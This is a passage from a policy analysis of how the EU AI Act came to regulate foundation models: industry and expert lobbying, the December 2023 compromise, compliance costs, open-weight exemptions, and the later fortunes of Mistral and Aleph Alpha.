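The main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the act's negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach to foundation models and general-purpose AI. Table.Media reported the letter on 17 November, the day before the three governments circulated a non-paper rejecting the same approach. The letter shows that opposition to the two tiers extended well beyond Mistral and Aleph Alpha, though the timing does not prove that it influenced the governments.

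Thirty-three industry representatives, apparently the heads of trade associations, signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) on 23 November. They wanted the act to:

- require only transparency for foundation models;
- let companies divide up responsibilities among themselves;
- avoid overlap with existing laws, such as those on medical devices and copyright.

They also said that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". To show the act's burden, they cited a cost of well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees to bring one AI product to market. But that cost comes from regulating applications, so a law that covered only uses would not remove it. Letting companies divide responsibilities by contract might not help the recruitment company either, because it has little power to negotiate with a large model developer.

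On 27 November 2023, DOT Europe and five other technology associations (BSA, CCIA, the Developers Alliance, eco and ITI) published *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control*. They objected to new copyright requirements and to classifying models by criteria with no clear link to the risk of the resulting product. They asked for wide consultation before anyone set a technical threshold. But they also wanted the act to "formalize a mechanism" for developers to tell deployers about their models' capabilities and limitations.

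By the end of November, parts of the industry accepted that the act should help information flow from model developers to their customers. The harder dispute was whether developers must also test their models for dangers and reduce any they find. The German MEP Axel Voss thought even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency, cybersecurity and information. Meyer quotes him as saying this was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act".

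### Where the experts disagreed

The experts who favoured rules for developers had different fears. Before the November dispute, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute and others published a policy brief with 57 further signatories. They wanted the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not exempt the original developers, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Several of them are best known for work on discrimination and other harms that AI already causes.

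Another group worried more about the most advanced systems. BusinessLIVE's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023) reported that in October 2023 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for developers to be legally liable for foreseeable and preventable harm from "frontier" systems. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned of misuse and even loss of control in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*. The groups overlapped, since Bengio's article in *Le Monde* also covered disinformation, fraud and unreliable industrial products.

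These priorities lead to different laws. Daniel Privitera, head of the Berlin centre KIRA, told Table.Media that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. But Hacker thought transparency and copyright duties were too little for ordinary foundation models, which can also carry significant risks, and he wanted rules on cybersecurity, content moderation and risk reduction for them as well. He proposed lowering the threshold for the strictest tier from the Spanish presidency's 10^26 computing operations in training to 10^24, so that the tier would cover GPT-4 and its main competitors.

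The industry associations had a point about such thresholds. Researchers at FIZ Karlsruhe, a German information institute, later made the same criticism of the Commission's planned guidelines for general-purpose models. Their *Stellungnahme zur Regulierung von universeller KI* argues that training compute alone reveals little about a model's actual risks or abilities and that developers could find ways around the limit. Compute may still be a useful first sign that a model should be tested more closely for dangerous abilities, but it is a poor guide to bias, because a small model can learn to mark down women's CVs as easily as a large one.

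## Would rules for models have harmed European startups and open-source developers?

Mistral and Aleph Alpha also argued that binding rules would hurt European developers more than their American rivals. So far, there is little sign that the law the EU adopted has held Mistral back, and Aleph Alpha's retreat from large models had more obvious causes. But the law is milder than Parliament's text, so the companies' worst predictions remain untested.

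### The cost of compliance

Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A company needs legal advice, written procedures and somebody who understands the rules, whether it has 20 customers or 20 million. Google can spread that cost over its large sales, while a new company has to pay it from the money it raised to build its product. If the cost discourages European developers, Europe will have to buy its AI from the United States.

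At a National Assembly hearing on 12 May 2026, Mensch warned that a foreign supplier could cut off AI that essential services or the armed forces rely on (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He also said that Europe would have no leverage over the US if it imported all its digital services from there.

About 150 business leaders and others opposed Parliament's text in a June 2023 open letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). They objected that it would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of use, and predicted "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". They thought innovative companies would then probably move abroad and investors would withdraw their money from European AI. Cédric O went further in 2023 and warned that the act could kill Mistral.

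Mistral's three other founders and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the letter, but nobody from Aleph Alpha did. O signed as a former secretary of state, without mentioning Mistral. Most signatories ran companies, such as Carrefour, Heineken and Dr. Oetker, that would use AI models rather than develop them.

The letter was less hostile to regulation than the non-paper that followed in November. Its signatories accepted an "undeniable need" for appropriate rules and said safety tests before release deserved consideration. They wanted the law to set only general principles, which a specialised EU regulator would apply and update in consultation with business. This may be why Philipp Hacker could sign it, even though by November he was calling for strict duties on foundation models.

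The signatories gave no figures for the costs they feared. A later study by the German AI Association and the investment firm General Catalyst estimated that AI compliance could cost a startup €200,000 a year and take more than 12 months to put in place, according to Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025). Both organisations had an interest in the result, because the association lobbies for AI companies and General Catalyst is listed as an existing investor in Mistral AI's funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

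Even so, the estimated bill would take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. Aleph Alpha had revenue of €944,958 in 2023, according to Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*, a profile that cites the company's annual accounts. A bill of €200,000 would have taken 21% of that. The same bill would be 0.02% of the €1 billion in revenue that Mistral was aiming for by the end of 2026.

But revenue is a misleading measure for a company that trains its own models, because such companies spend far more than they earn in their early years. Aleph Alpha made a net loss of €18.8 million in 2023, and another €200,000 in costs would have increased it by about 1%. The estimate also covers AI compliance in general, so part of it may come from the rules for high-risk uses, which the two companies were prepared to accept.

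The fixed-cost argument is therefore more convincing for small companies that build applications, and many of them wanted rules for the models. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, supported regulating foundation models. A small firm that builds on someone else's model, like the recruitment company in the earlier example, depends on the developer's tests and documentation.

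Another reply was that the Spanish presidency's two-tier approach would have imposed the expensive duties only on the most powerful models, so a small developer would have had to do little more than document its work. A further reply was that moving abroad would not have freed a company from the act, which applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. OpenAI has to follow the same rules as Mistral when selling to a French bank. A founder in California can still launch at home first and deal with European law later, but Mistral would have gained little by leaving because it makes about 75% of its sales in Europe.

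### Open models

The argument about open-source developers concerns control as well as cost. Mistral published the weights, or trained parameters, of its first model, so anyone could download it, change it and run it on their own machines. Such models are often called open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

Open weights let researchers examine a model directly instead of through a company's public interface. They also help competition, because a customer can keep its data in-house and a new company can build on a good model without paying to train one. Mensch told the National Assembly that releasing the models was a means of decentralising AI and displacing established companies. Openness gave Mistral a way into a market that American companies dominated.

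The developer of an open-weight model cannot see who uses it, filter their requests or close their accounts, so it could not comply with a law that required it to monitor every later use. Parliament's text required a quality management system even for open-source models, and a university group with no revenue would struggle to run one.

The same lack of control is the main reason to test open models before release. If OpenAI discovers that a model on its servers helps people write malware, it can fix or withdraw the model. Mistral can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards.

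Most of the duties in Parliament's text applied before release, when developers of open models have as much control over their models as other developers do. Their loss of control after release is therefore a weak objection to those duties. The burden on universities and volunteers is a stronger objection, but it supports exempting small open projects more than leaving all models out of the law.

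### The compromise of December 2023

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Articles 51 to 55 of the act, as adopted in 2024, contain the main duties. The developer of any general-purpose AI model, as the act calls foundation models, must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
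- publish a summary of the content used in training.

If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this group, once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, but the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold, taking into account its abilities and number of users.

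| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All models** | Testing, risk reduction, documentation, registration | Model card | Documentation, information for customers, copyright policy, training summary |
| **Most powerful models** | No extra tier | No extra tier | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| **Open-source models** | Same duties | Model card | Exempt from the documentation and customer-information duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
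| **Maximum fine** | €10 million or 2% of turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

For ordinary models, the result is closer to the non-paper than to Parliament's text, except that the duties are binding. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that most of Parliament's requirements, such as checks on fundamental rights, had disappeared. It also said that only GPT-4 then met the threshold for the stricter requirements. Google's Gemini Ultra probably met it too, but the group was right that very few models did. For the most powerful models, Parliament got much of what it wanted, and the maximum fine is higher than Parliament had proposed.

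The open-source exemption is narrow. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Aleph Alpha's Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control would probably not qualify. Its weights are on the public platform Hugging Face, but its licence allows only non-commercial research and education, according to Europe Alternatives.

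### Does a powerful model need permission?

O told the National Assembly in May 2026 that a developer must "request an authorisation" once training a language model takes more than a certain amount of computing power. This is wrong. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model, though the Commission can later demand changes to a particular model or order it off the market.

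When Chatelain asked which articles caused problems, O could not remember, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. He said the rules were a problem for small new companies, but not for one like Mistral, which had raised a lot of money.

A rough calculation suggests that few such companies reach the stricter tier. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about €14 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. A company that can pay for that can probably afford €200,000 for compliance, about 1.4% of the computing bill.

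O has a better point about the future. He expects very powerful models to become easier to train, and as chips get cheaper, smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold. The Commission can raise the threshold to keep up with technology, but small developers will depend on it to do so in time.

### What the companies said about the deal

Both companies found the result acceptable. "In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us," Mensch told *Le Monde*, in an interview that Corporate Europe Observatory quoted in March 2024. He still objected to any duty to disclose business secrets. Andrulis called the then-current version "fine" and said "a lot of work" had significantly improved it late in the process.

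Aleph Alpha's first reaction had been more cautious. In a statement on 12 December 2023, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise and said recent changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas, but worried that the many undefined legal terms would create uncertainty for small providers. In January 2024 Andrulis said the act could divert founders' energy from innovation into compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). Elsewhere he called the act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", as MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* reported.

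These verdicts don't prove the earlier warnings were false. O's warning that the act could kill Mistral came before the deal, and the companies can say they were relieved because the negotiators removed the dangerous parts. But the final act still imposes binding duties on every general-purpose model, which both companies had opposed. If those duties were manageable, the companies at least overstated the need to keep models out of the law.

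In March 2025, when Germany's prospective governing parties were discussing changes to the act, Andrulis told Sifted that plenty of small things could be improved, but he worried that reopening the law would take a while and create new uncertainty. By then, he seemed to care more about stable rules than lighter ones.

### Mistral under the act

Mensch testified in May 2026 that Mistral had a valuation of €12 billion and 1,000 employees, with no fewer than five people, or 0.5% of the staff, in compliance. Their work also covers data protection and copyright law, so the AI Act accounts for only part of that share. The figure does not include outside lawyers or the time engineers spend on documentation and testing.

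Mensch called this burden manageable for a company of Mistral's size, though tiresome. He worried more that the overlapping rules would frighten new founders and make them want to leave for the US. "We are losing many entrepreneurs," he said. Mistral had 22 employees in mid-2023, so five compliance staff would have equaled 23% of its workforce, although a company that small would hardly have needed all five.

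He told the committee that the act would come into force that August, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied to new models since August 2025. His team was therefore already working under those rules, although the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until August 2026.

Mistral is probably also subject to the stricter tier. Mensch said it was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026, enough to pay for many training runs above the threshold. If Mistral has trained a model above it, the company has to evaluate its most powerful models and reduce their risks, much as Parliament had wanted for all foundation models. This is the best available evidence against O's warning, though Mistral is now much richer than it was in 2023.

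At O's hearing, the day after Mensch's, Chatelain said she was delighted that the act had not stopped Mistral from developing. O replied that Mistral predated the act and that whether anyone could have founded the company afterwards was "a very good question". Chatelain pointed out that people in France were still starting many AI companies.

O had already partly answered this himself earlier in the hearing, when he mentioned that LeCun had recently founded a startup and raised €1 billion within weeks "on a simple idea", which he thought would have been impossible in France or Europe ten years before. LeCun had signed the letter predicting that investors would withdraw their money from European AI. He is an unusually famous founder, so his success is weak evidence of what an unknown 25-year-old could do. But Mistral's founders were not typical either, since they had worked for large American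 AI companies. There is little record of people who decide not to start a company, and Mensch gave no figures for the entrepreneurs Europe was losing.

Both men also blamed other things more than the AI Act. Mensch said the main burden was Europe's fragmented market, where a company must set up a new legal entity and learn new labour, tax and share-option rules in each country. O said the first problem was money, because even in a perfectly favourable environment European companies would lack the capital to compete with American ones.

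On 8 September 2026, Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported Mistral's latest funding round. In its announcement, Mistral put its value at more than €21 billion and called the round the largest equity fundraising by a European technology company. Investors evidently do not regard the act as fatal to the company. Mistral appeals partly to customers who want an alternative to American suppliers, so demand for European AI may have outweighed any harm from the rules.

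Mistral continued to seek relief from the act while preparing to comply with it. In early July 2025, Mensch joined dozens of other European executives in an open letter asking the EU to pause the act's main obligations for two years, but the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice by the end of July. Developers can sign this code to show how they meet the act's binding duties, whereas the codes in the non-paper were meant to replace such duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi did not limit Mistral's signature to particular chapters.

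### Aleph Alpha's change of course

Aleph Alpha told the Commission that it would sign only the transparency and copyright chapters. It had stopped competing to build the most powerful models and now sold businesses AI products, some of them based on other developers' models. The third chapter, on safety, was therefore no longer relevant to it, and the decision not to sign that chapter was not a protest against the safety rules.

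The Logic dates Aleph Alpha's exit from the foundation-model business to the middle of 2024, and Europe Alternatives dates the strategic shift to 5 September that year. By September, the act had been in force for about a month, but the duties for general-purpose models were still almost a year away. Andrulis gave a commercial reason for the change, saying that "having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model", though Aleph Alpha may have wanted to avoid future costs. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of model that powers chatbots.

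Lack of capital probably hurt Aleph Alpha more than the law did. Of the nearly €500 million that the company announced in November 2023, only about €110 million was equity, according to Europe Alternatives, and the rest was research funding and commitments to place orders. Mistral raised €385 million a month later. Aleph Alpha had less than €1 million in annual revenue and could not keep up with competitors that were spending hundreds of millions on computing power. Mistral faced the same European rules and continued to train large models.

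Aleph Alpha did not stop developing models altogether. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). But it will probably not remain an independent German company. According to Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026), it announced a merger with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, in April 2026, and the two signed the agreement on 16 September. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulators' approval when they signed, and the companies had not announced its completion by early December.

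Cohere's shareholders will reportedly own 90% of the new company and Aleph Alpha's 10%. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cites a source who said Cohere was in effect buying the smaller company. Germany's best-known AI developer will be largely foreign-owned, as opponents of strict rules had feared, though its new owners will be Canadian rather than American.

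It is hard to blame the act for this, because merging with Cohere doesn't avoid the rules. Cohere has to obey them too when it offers its models in the EU. European regulation may even have made Aleph Alpha more attractive to Cohere. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* lists regulatory expertise and relationships with German public-sector clients among the things Aleph Alpha brings to the deal.
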